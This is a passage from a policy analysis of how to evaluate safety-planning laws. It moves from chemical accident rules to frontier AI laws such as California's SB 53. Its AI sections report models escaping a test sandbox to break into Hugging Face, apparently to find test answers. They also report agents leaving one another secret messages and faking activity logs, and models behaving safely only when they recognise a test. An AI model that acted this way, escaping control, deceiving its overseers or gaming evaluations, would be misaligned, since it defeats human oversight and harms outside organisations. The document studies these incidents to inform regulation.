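Comparing city water plants in states with and without their own OSHA programs can isolate part of a bundle of rules. Many American water utilities store chlorine, and federal OSHA has no authority over state and local government employers. A city's water plant therefore comes under the OSHA rule only if its state runs its own OSHA program. Elsewhere it usually falls into EPA's Program 2, which omits five duties that Program 3 imposes: managing changes to equipment, checking it before start-up, overseeing contractors, involving employees, and issuing permits for welding and similar work.

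Comparing water plants in the two sets of states would show what those five duties and OSHA enforcement add. EPA's program has 1,449 facilities in the category that includes government-owned water plants. If these were split evenly between the two sets of states and had accidents at the program's average rate, it would take about nine years to detect a halving of the accident rate. The five duties probably reduce accidents by less than half, so the study would need much longer.

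When either of two rules could prevent the same accident, even perfect data would not determine how to divide the credit between them. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, describe a rule on rest for train crews that regulators expected to cut accidents from human error by 67%. The regulators expected another rule, which required automatic braking, to prevent 80% of those accidents. They therefore credited the rest rule with 67% of the remaining 20%, or about 13% of the total.

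If we count the rest rule first, it is credited with 67%, and automatic braking is credited with 80% of the remaining 33%, or about 26%. The total is about 93% in either order. A legislator deciding whether to repeal the rest rule needs the 13% figure, which is the protection that would be lost if the rule were repealed and automatic braking stayed.

### Process tracing and expert judgment

When a law starts to cover everyone on the same date, the records start late, and the harm is rare, the best available evidence may come from inside individual plants. Process tracing follows a case step by step and looks for evidence that would be likely if the law had caused each step and unlikely otherwise.

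Suppose a refinery installed a second high-level alarm in 1995, and the alarm later stopped a tank from overflowing. The evaluator would check whether the alarm was among the recommendations from the hazard analysis that OSHA required. If the company had ordered the alarm before the analysis, the law did not cause the purchase. A budget request for the alarm that managers had rejected before the analysis would be stronger evidence that the law caused the purchase, especially if they approved it afterward.

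Suppose the evaluator finds a memo that justifies the alarm by citing the rule. Such a memo might exist roughly 60% of the time if the law caused the purchase and 20% of the time if it did not, since engineers also cite rules to get money for things they already want. The memo is three times as likely in the first case, so finding it should raise the evaluator's belief that the law caused the purchase from 50% to 75%.

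A few well-documented cases can show that a law prevented some accidents, but they can't show how many. Choosing the cases at random from all the recommendations in plants' hazard analyses would reduce bias, because a company asked for examples will offer its successes. Investigations of explosions have the opposite bias, since they mostly show plans that failed.

Experts can also estimate how many past accidents a rule would have prevented. According to Aiken and Brumbaugh, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this when it required airlines to have safety management systems, which resemble planning mandates. Its staff read the investigations of 123 accidents involving human error and estimated the probability that such a system would have prevented each one, usually 20%. The Federal Transit Administration could not assign any probability for a similar rule and described the benefits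 in words instead.

The FAA used a single 2009 crash near Buffalo to justify four rules. It gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05 of preventing the crash, and made sure that the sum did not exceed 1. Treating the sum, 0.95, as the probability that the four rules together would have prevented the crash assumes that no two of them would have prevented it in the same circumstances. If the rules worked independently, that probability would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95), or about 0.70.

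The FAA's estimates also came from the agency that wanted the rules. Structured expert judgment reduces this problem by asking several outside experts to answer separately. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the evaluator knows, and the evaluator gives more weight to those who do better. This makes the estimates more credible, but the evaluator can't test the experts on how often a planning law prevents explosions, because nobody knows the answer.

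### Break-even analysis

Regulators who can't estimate a rule's effect often calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost:

*Break-even reduction = yearly cost of the rule / yearly harm without it*

Aiken and Brumbaugh give the example of a training rule for new truck and bus drivers. The rule would pay for itself if it cut crashes by 3.61%, and many people would find a reduction of that size plausible without a study.

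EPA's 2024 amendments to its chemical accident rule are harder to evaluate. They require all refineries and chemical plants in Program 3 to look for safer technologies, require some of them to adopt at least one practicable measure, and add audits and other duties. EPA estimated that the amendments would cost $256.9 million a year and that reportable accidents in 2016–2020 caused $540 million in damage a year. The amendments would therefore have to prevent about 48% of that damage to cover their cost. This percentage changes greatly with the estimate of harm.

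| Yearly harm without the amendments | $ million | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's average for 2016–2020 | 540 | 48% |
| Adding a $750 million loss at the Philadelphia refinery, spread over five years | 690 | 37% |
| EPA's average plus lost production at twice the on-site property damage | 1,449 | 18% |
| The costliest year | 700 | 37% |
| The least costly year | 100 | 257% |

The insurance broker Marsh estimated the refinery loss, and its estimate is well above the $300 million one mentioned earlier. The lost production figure comes from Marsh's data on petrochemical accidents, which EPA cites. That figure probably overstates the loss to society, since competitors can make up some of the production.

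EPA argued that preventing one high-cost accident a year would cover the cost. But in the least costly year, all the accidents together caused only about $100 million of damage, so preventing any one of them would not have covered it.

Counting lost home value as a harm could make the amendments easier to justify. EPA cites a study that found a total loss of $39.5 billion in home values near 661 facilities that had accidents with off-site effects. That is about $60 million per facility, so preventing four or five such accidents a year would be enough to justify the amendments. But prices may fall partly because buyers learn from the accident that the plant is dangerous, and the plant was just as dangerous before the accident.

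Catastrophes are the hardest to include. At EPA's values, the Phillips explosion cost about $2 billion, so preventing one like it every eight years would cover the amendments' cost. EPA counts over 3,700 deaths at Bhopal. At its value of $10.4 million per death, preventing one accident on that scale every 150 years would also cover the cost. No accident record is long enough to show whether the amendments would prevent catastrophes at either rate.

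The costs are uncertain too. About two-thirds of the estimated cost is for safer technologies that plants have yet to choose. Replacing or modifying a single refinery unit that uses hydrogen fluoride could cost between $50 million and $900 million. Aiken and Brumbaugh argue that break-even analysis gives little insight into safety management rules because nobody knows the full cost until firms have assessed their risks and decided what to do.

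### The 2024 amendments under review

In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the amendments, and in February 2026 it proposed removing most of them. Under the proposal, plants would have to evaluate safer technologies only when they build new processes.

In the proposal, EPA uses break-even analysis to argue against the duty to adopt safer technologies. That duty costs about $168 million a year, and accidents at the plants it covers caused an average of $278 million of damage a year in 2014–2023. To break even, the duty would have to prevent at least 60% of the damage, or 75% counting the cost of the studies that plants must do first. EPA says it knows of no data suggesting that the duty would reduce the damage by even half.

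These percentages are higher than the 48% for the whole package partly because they compare the cost of the most expensive duty with damage at only the plants it covers. This comparison is a fairer test of that duty, since the duty can't prevent accidents elsewhere. But it still leaves out lost production, house prices and catastrophes. The lack of data also proves little about a duty that has not yet begun.

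EPA has used the same accident register to argue both for and against stricter rules. In 2024 it argued that plants needed stricter rules because serious accidents "continue to occur." In 2026 it argued that the 45% fall in accidents shows that many plants already have successful programs. Neither conclusion follows from the counts, because accidents would continue even under a rule that prevented half of them, and they could fall for reasons unrelated to safety programs.

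The proposal also points out that most accidents with off-site effects happened at plants that don't have to adopt safer technologies. The 662 plants that do have to are only 6% of all facilities, but they had 91 of the 335 accidents, or 27%. Their accident rate was about six times that of the other plants, partly because a recent accident is one of the reasons a plant is in the group.

The amendments were still in force in August 2026, when Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) described the repeal as a proposal. According to Mondaq, EPA said it expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. If it does, plants will never have to comply with most of the 2024 duties, and evaluators will have no accident record to estimate the effect of those duties from.

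## What could be learned about the effect of frontier AI safety plans

Governments have begun to use planning mandates for the most advanced AI models, which might help someone make a weapon or might attack computer systems without being told to. The laws require developers to assess such risks, publish a safety plan and follow it. An evaluator can ask the same eight questions about these laws as about the chemical accident rules, although the data are much worse.

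### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year have the most duties. They must:

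- publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they respond to incidents, and then comply with it
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

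Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites both as signs of a growing consensus that developers should have to publish safety frameworks. According to Mondaq, the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

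In the European Union, duties for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision* that signatories must assess their safety framework at least once a year and send each update, with a changelog, to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding similar duties. On November 19, one of its sponsors released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according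 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Too few developers and too few catastrophes

SB 53 clearly defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

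Nobody knows how often a developer would cause a catastrophe without the law. Suppose the chance is 1% per developer each year and the law halves it. Suppose also that the law covers ten developers and misses ten similar ones, which is far more favorable to the study than reality. By the formula for rare accidents, the study would need about 4,700 developer-years in each group. Collecting them would take about 470 years, during which there would be about 70 catastrophes. Even with a base rate of 10%, or an average of one catastrophe a year among the ten uncovered developers, the study would take 47 years.

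A few years without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about whether the law works. If ten covered developers go three years without one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on each developer's annual risk. With a 1% annual risk in the law's absence, this record is only 1.16 times as likely if the law halves the risk as if it has no effect. Someone who gave the law a 50% chance of halving the risk should now give it 54%.

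Both calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe for AI. If the risk doubles every year as models improve, three years without an incident are compatible with a rate of up to 34% per developer in the fourth year, because all the evidence comes from weaker models. Developers also use similar methods, so the same flaw could affect several at once. Ten developers may therefore provide much less independent evidence than ten chemical plants.

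### Almost nobody to compare

SB 53 defines developers by computing power and revenue, not by where they are based, so it covers nearly every leading American developer and leaves few to compare them with. Comparing states doesn't help either. Utah considered a similar bill in 2026, but it died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers sell the same models in Utah as in California, so any safeguard that SB 53 produces protects people in both states. That makes Utah a poor comparison, though a state where a bill failed can be a good one when the bill regulates factories.

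An evaluator might compare developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue, since the smaller ones don't have to publish a framework. But very few companies are near that line, and a successful one could cross it within months. The evaluator could also use Chinese developers as a comparison, but they face different rules and may disclose less about what goes wrong.

Developers outside the law may also have safety plans already. Naver, a South Korean company, is one of 12 developers whose frameworks Zhu collected. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025, before SB 53 took effect. According to the law's preamble, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

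It is hard to choose a baseline for evaluating SB 53 because developers were already writing safety plans before it made them binding. Twelve developers published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary safety commitments. The same year, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Some companies may have written plans because they expected a law, and others would have done so anyway. A 2025 baseline already includes most of the planning, so the estimate would cover only what SB 53 added by making the plans binding. An earlier baseline would mean comparing very different models.

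AI capabilities change too fast for a simple before-and-after comparison to show a law's effect. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If better models would have doubled the number of serious incidents in a year and the law halved it, the number would stay the same and the law would appear to have had no effect.

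### Plans that change after publication

Developers often rewrite their safety plans, which makes it hard for an evaluator to treat "has a safety plan" as a single condition that a developer either meets or doesn't. Zhu's study suggests that outsiders can easily miss what changed.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, strength or triggering threshold, and then checked whether a reader would learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision.

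Eight of the revisions came with a written account and together contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not clearly identify 252 of these changes (64%). They did not mention 118 (30%) even in general terms. In one case, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from one of its thresholds. Its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

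Excluding new commitments, about three-quarters of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Accounts left out 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If we count those as strengthening the plans, the share of changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment falls to just under half.

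The 64% probably overstates how much developers leave out across all their revisions, because it excludes five Anthropic revisions that came with a marked-up copy showing every edit. It also depends on how finely Zhu divided the plans, and falls to 49% when the unit is a section instead of a commitment. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. When two other models recoded a sample, the rates changed by only a few points, but all the models followed Zhu's instructions.

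Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Accounts failed to identify 60% of material changes before and 67% after. If every change were independent, the difference could be anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The true uncertainty is larger because the changes come from only three revisions before and five after.

Coglianese and Lazer's model gives good reason to worry about weaker plans, because enforcing a plan creates an incentive for the firm to promise less. A developer can comply with SB 53 by keeping a difficult promise or by replacing it with an easier one. But 78% of the changes made before the law weakened a commitment, compared with 72% of those made after, so these data don't show that the law caused the weakening.

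SB 53 seems to have produced some documents. Anthropic published the first version of a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. According to Zhu, the framework's promise to justify material changes within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly. This similarity is strong evidence that the law caused the promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's models became safer.

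It is harder to find out whether developers follow their plans. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local.

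### Unauthorised access to outside systems in 2026

No catastrophe of the kind SB 53 defines has been publicly attributed to a frontier model, but several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents happen often enough to be counted, and they seem related to the harm because SB 53 lists loss of control and unsupervised cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks.

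The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI software and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Anadolu Agency reports that the tests behind Anthropic's three cases went back to April. The other dates come mainly from press reports.

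| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Who disclosed it, and when | A critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models entered Hugging Face's systems | July 11–13 | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI on July 21 | The state says no, but part of the definition may fit |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, by July 30 | Anthropic on July 30 | Probably not, unless the models deceived Anthropic |
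| OpenAI agents took over a German website | May | Unclear, but by September 4 | Reuters on September 4 | Probably not, unless the agents deceived OpenAI |
| Meta's AI entered outside systems | By early September | Meta, by early September | Meta, between late July and early September | Probably not, unless the AI deceived Meta |

#### What the law counts

The first three of the four parts of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident require harm. They cover death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophe, and death or injury from a loss of control. None of the four cases in the table is known to have hurt anyone or caused damage on the scale of a catastrophe.

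The fourth part requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

The Hugging Face case comes close to this definition. Mission Local reports that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But though the test was designed to elicit hacking, it's not obvious that it was also designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

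An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That was before METR, a research nonprofit, published its findings about the messages and logs in late August. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

California legislators amended the definition of a critical safety incident so that some categories include only incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state will publish its first yearly summary of these incidents in 2027, and the number could be zero even though several models broke into outside systems in 2026. The summary will also combine all developers without naming them, so an evaluator won't be able to calculate a rate for each developer.

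#### What the public record misses

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The attorney general also says the company withheld details of dozens of incidents, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*. These are one side's claims, and not every loss of control involves a model entering an outside system. But they suggest that public disclosures undercount control failures.

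We can't rank developers' safety by the number of incidents they have disclosed. A company that has disclosed none may have safer models, or it may monitor them less closely or not disclose the incidents it finds. NPR reports that OpenAI had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. If a law leads developers to monitor their models more closely, they could report more incidents, which could hide a real fall in control failures.

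The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors less has more time before it must report. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack first, and the public learned of it within days. The public took at least three months to learn of the German case, and may have taken about as long to learn of the earliest of Anthropic's cases. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and incidents that nobody noticed can't appear in the table.

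Even what counts as one incident is unclear. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator could count this as one incident or as 700, but treating the 700 as independent events would make the data look far more informative than they are.

The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, examined only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An evaluator would need that information to find out whether OpenAI had followed its safety plan and whether the plan made any difference.

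### Model evaluations as surrogates

Developers test their models far more often than the models cause serious incidents, so test results could serve as a surrogate outcome. But many tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer. A safety plan isn't meant to make models worse at such tasks, so these scores will probably rise whether or not the law works. A more useful measure is how often a model does something harmful with its safeguards switched on, such as using systems without permission.

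The main problem is that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and behaves normally otherwise, then:

*Measured rate of harmful behaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)*

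Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises half of the tests and behaves safely in those. The measured rate is 5%. If its successor is equally harmful in real tasks but recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1%. An evaluator would report an 80% reduction in harmful behaviour, although the rate in real tasks was still 10%.

A safety plan could cause this error. If a developer trains a model until it passes the tests, the model may learn to behave safely or to recognise tests. The test score improves either way, so it fails the condition that a surrogate must capture the law's whole effect on the harm.

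The Hugging Face attack shows another way a test score can be misleading. The models were looking for the answers to a hacking test. If they had found them and nobody had noticed, their scores would have overstated their ability to solve the test problems. The attack also happened during the kind of evaluation that safety plans usually call for. A law that leads developers to run more of these tests could cause more escapes, at least until developers contain the models better. An evaluator therefore has to subtract the harm caused by testing from any harm it prevents.

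Comparing developers' results is difficult because they use different tests and thresholds. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's risk management frameworks as still immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". An evaluator could partly solve the comparison problem by running the same tests on older and newer models from several developers. However, the newer models may recognise more often that they are being tested, or may have seen the answers in training.

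### Risks that move and other changes

AI risks can shift, much as chemical risks do when plants close or relocate. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a model. If a developer responds by using a risky model only inside the company, the state receives a confidential summary, but the public sees one fewer risky release. This could be a real improvement, because fewer people can misuse the model. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the Hugging Face attack involved a prototype OpenAI had not intended to release, so keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger.

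Users could also move to models from developers the law doesn't cover, which would be a form of leakage. Evaluators can't easily look for bunching just below 10²⁶ operations, because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used.

Other events in 2026 could easily explain any improvement in 2027. Diario TI reports that by August 18, OpenAI had strengthened its containment of models, expanded its monitoring and slowed some of its training. The attack on Hugging Face gave it an obvious reason to do so, even without a new law. Major AI companies also signed a nonbinding White House agreement on responsible development.

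California's lawsuit complicates evaluation further because it relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If another developer improves its safeguards because it fears a similar suit, that is an effect of these older laws and not of SB 53. New York's law takes effect soon afterwards, and an evaluator won't be able to use incident counts to separate its effect from those of the attack, the lawsuit and SB 53.

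### Whether a law is worth having if nobody can prove it works

A sceptic can argue that no feasible study will show whether these laws prevent catastrophes. Developers had safety plans before the laws, can weaken them afterwards and know better than any outsider whether the plans are followed. Supporters can credit the laws if there is no catastrophe and say they were too weak if there is one. On this view, legislators should prefer rules with checkable results, such as a required safeguard that an inspector can test.

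In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) make a different case for SB 53. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies choose their safety measures but requires them to disclose information, which should help governments write better rules later. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had already described the law this way in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

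This argument requires that the law produce information policymakers would otherwise lack, which an evaluator can check without proving that the law prevents catastrophes. The early evidence is mixed. Published plans made Zhu's study possible, but most of the developers had published plans voluntarily. The public learned about the year's most serious incidents from Hugging Face, the developers, outside researchers and journalists, and SB 53 didn't require a public report of any of those incidents.

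The incidents did change what people wanted from the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The new draft of the FRONTIER Act would also expand incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This supports the idea that evidence about AI risks leads to policy changes, but that evidence did not come from SB 53.

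The law may also give officials useful information that nobody outside the government can see. Developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and employees can report dangers to the authorities. Ziosi acknowledges that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Carnegie argument is a good reason to have a law like SB 53, but a much weaker one if the law leaves out the incidents that people most need to know about.

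### What researchers can study now

Researchers cannot determine whether these laws prevent catastrophes, or how much the laws in California, New York and the EU each contribute. They can study several earlier steps in the causal chain, but the results would not show that the risk of catastrophe had fallen.

| Question | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law change developers' plans? | Dated versions of the plans, and internal documents that cite the law | Most developers already had plans |
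| Do developers follow their plans? | Reports on new models, employees' reports and court records | Developers write most of the records |
| Do developers disclose incidents sooner? | Dates when incidents happened, were noticed and became public | Incidents that nobody noticed have no dates |
| Do models escape control less often? | Developers' internal logs | Monitoring improves at the same time |

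A researcher could check whether developers follow their plans by choosing commitments at random from a framework and looking for evidence of each in the developer's reports on its next few models. SB 53 requires those reports to summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. If a result is missing, the researcher could ask the developer why, since the omission doesn't prove that a test was skipped. If the California lawsuit goes to trial, it may also produce internal records that show whether OpenAI's public account was complete.

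Losses of control may be common enough for a statistical study. Detecting a halving of their rate takes roughly 70 independent events, and California alleges that OpenAI alone had more than 80. The researcher would need to know how many hours the agents ran, since a company that doubles its use of agents may have twice as many incidents without becoming less safe. The researcher would also have to count incidents with a shared cause as a cluster, which could greatly reduce the effective number of events, and apply the same detection method to old and new logs. If the rate fell, that would show that OpenAI had become better at controlling its models, but the researcher would still have to find out why.

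## Writing a frontier AI safety plan law so that it can be evaluated

The wording of a law largely determines how well the data and comparisons it makes available can show its effects. However the law is written, AI catastrophes will be too rare for a count of them to show whether it works. But a well-written law can produce good evidence on whether developers follow their safety plans, report incidents and keep control of their models, often at little cost.

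### Checking evaluability in advance

Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, developed evaluability assessment in the 1970s. Many federal social programs had goals that nobody could measure or activities with no plausible link to those goals, as Trevisan and Huang (2003), in *Evaluability Assessment*, explain. An assessment looks for such problems before anyone pays for a full evaluation. Leviton, Khan and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluability Assessment to Improve Public Health Policies, Programs, and Practices*, list Wholey's six steps:

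1. Involve the people who will use the results.
2. Clarify what the program is supposed to do.
3. Find out what it does in practice.
4. Agree on any changes to its activities or goals.
5. Compare possible evaluation designs.
6. Agree on priorities and on how to use the results.

An assessor of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would have difficulty at step 2. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* treats the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, while other supporters may expect it to prevent catastrophes. The law could generate evidence without preventing catastrophes. Trevisan and Huang describe a similar disagreement over a Georgia program between universities, which wanted more research, and their partner companies, which wanted products to sell.

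Few of the early assessments led to evaluations, according to Leviton and colleagues. Evaluators carried out more than 50 assessments in the late 1970s and 1980s, but use of the method dropped after Wholey left government, and a later search found only eight from 1986 to 2000. A drafter who wants an evaluation should therefore have the law require and fund one.

### Experiments in regulation

In the United States, officials evaluate many rules only before they take effect, when they know least about them. Greenstone (2009) argues in *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* that legislators should write laws so that researchers can test them, for instance by first applying them to a small group of randomly chosen firms. Where random selection is impossible, an agency can use an objective score to decide whom a program covers. The Environmental Protection Agency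 did this when it ranked 690 hazardous waste sites for cleanup and chose the 400 or so that scored above 28.5. Researchers could then compare house prices near sites just above and just below that cutoff.

Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) argue in *Randomizing Law* that governments should assign different legal rules to people, firms or places at random. They recommend randomising the smallest unit that keeps groups under different rules from affecting each other. If the government randomises whole firms, the number of independent observations is the number of firms, however many people each firm affects.

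SB 53 as a whole applies to too few companies for a useful experiment. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law's main duties apply to five to eight companies. If a state randomly chose three of six developers to cover, there would be 20 possible selections, so even if all three covered developers did better than all three uncovered ones, the two-sided p-value would be 10%. The uncovered developers would also gain a competitive advantage, which could change how they behave.

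### Randomly chosen workplace inspections

A government can instead keep the same duties for everyone and randomise enforcement. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected firms in the same industries and regions.

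They estimated, using difference-in-differences, that an inspection cut injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the reductions lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the study found no loss of jobs or sales, though the sales estimate was imprecise (95% interval: −8.4% to +8.8%).

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of logged injuries because inspectors often make firms keep more complete logs. Levine notes that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An evaluator using the logs might have concluded that enforcement caused injuries.

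The study was not a true randomised trial. According to a Department of Labor review, the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its sample, so they had to look for matches among all uninspected firms. Some of those firms may have been drawn for inspection but never visited, which is why the review rated the evidence as moderate. An agency can easily avoid this problem by recording which firms were eligible, which it drew and which it inspected.

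The results also measure the effect of an inspection, not of the safety rules themselves. The same would be true of an experiment with AI audits.

### Stating what the law should change

A drafter should begin by stating how the law is supposed to reduce harm and which outcome would show that it had. SB 53's findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), are less specific. They mention accountability, competition and public trust as benefits of transparency, and describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects. An evaluator can't test a law against "public trust" without knowing whose trust to measure and how much it should rise.

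A more useful statement might be: "Developers will test each model for dangerous behaviour, fix what they find and follow their plans. As a result, models will enter outside systems without permission less often per million hours of use." It names several outcomes, so evaluators can find out at which step the law failed. If developers follow their plans but the rate of intrusions stays the same, the plans probably contain the wrong measures.

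### Collecting data before the duties begin

Illinois has left time to collect a baseline. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a plan and hire an auditor start a year later, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The disclosure statement that developers must file from 2027 covers company details such as ownership and contacts, so the state would need a separate requirement to collect baseline safety data.

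The law could have auditors check a sample of 2027 model releases against the plans that developers already publish, with no penalties for what they find. It could also require developers to keep their models' activity logs from now on, so that researchers can later search old and new logs with the same tools. Storage would cost money, but nobody can recreate deleted logs.

California already requires these developers to follow a plan, so a comparison with a 2027 baseline would estimate only what Illinois's law adds, chiefly the audits. The state should also ask for logs from 2025 and 2026, where they still exist, because developers may begin preparing for the audits during 2027.

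### One definition of an incident, with grades

SB 53 leaves out most incidents that hurt nobody, including most near misses. A drafter could instead define grades of incident, much as the chemical industry does for leaks and fires.

| Grade | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A catastrophe as the law defines it | A cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage |
| 2 | Death, injury or serious damage below that level | An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers |
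| 3 | A model got past its controls and reached the outside world, without serious harm | OpenAI's models entering Hugging Face's systems |
| 4 | A model got past one control and another stopped it | An agent leaving its test environment but failing to reach the internet |

Only grades 3 and 4 are likely to include enough events to study. As with any surrogate outcome, a fall in the number of these events wouldn't prove that catastrophes had become less likely.

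Developers will object that grade 4 could require thousands of reports. They could record these events automatically and send the state only a total, and reviewers could read a random sample. If a developer recorded 5,000 grade 4 events and reviewers found that 30 of 200 sampled events belonged in a higher grade, they would estimate that 15% of the total was misgraded, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 20%. Such checks would also discourage developers from grading incidents too low.

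California's reporting form is only required to ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. An evaluator would also need to know when the developer discovered the incident and who noticed it first. The state may be able to add other questions without a new law, because the statute lists what the form must include.

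States should use the same incident definition and keep it stable. California and Illinois list similar types of incident, but California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report one, while Illinois gives 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. California's Department of Technology can also recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the legislature adopts one, developers should report under both the old and new definitions for a year so that evaluators can measure how much the change affects the number of reported incidents.

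### Measuring how much the models run

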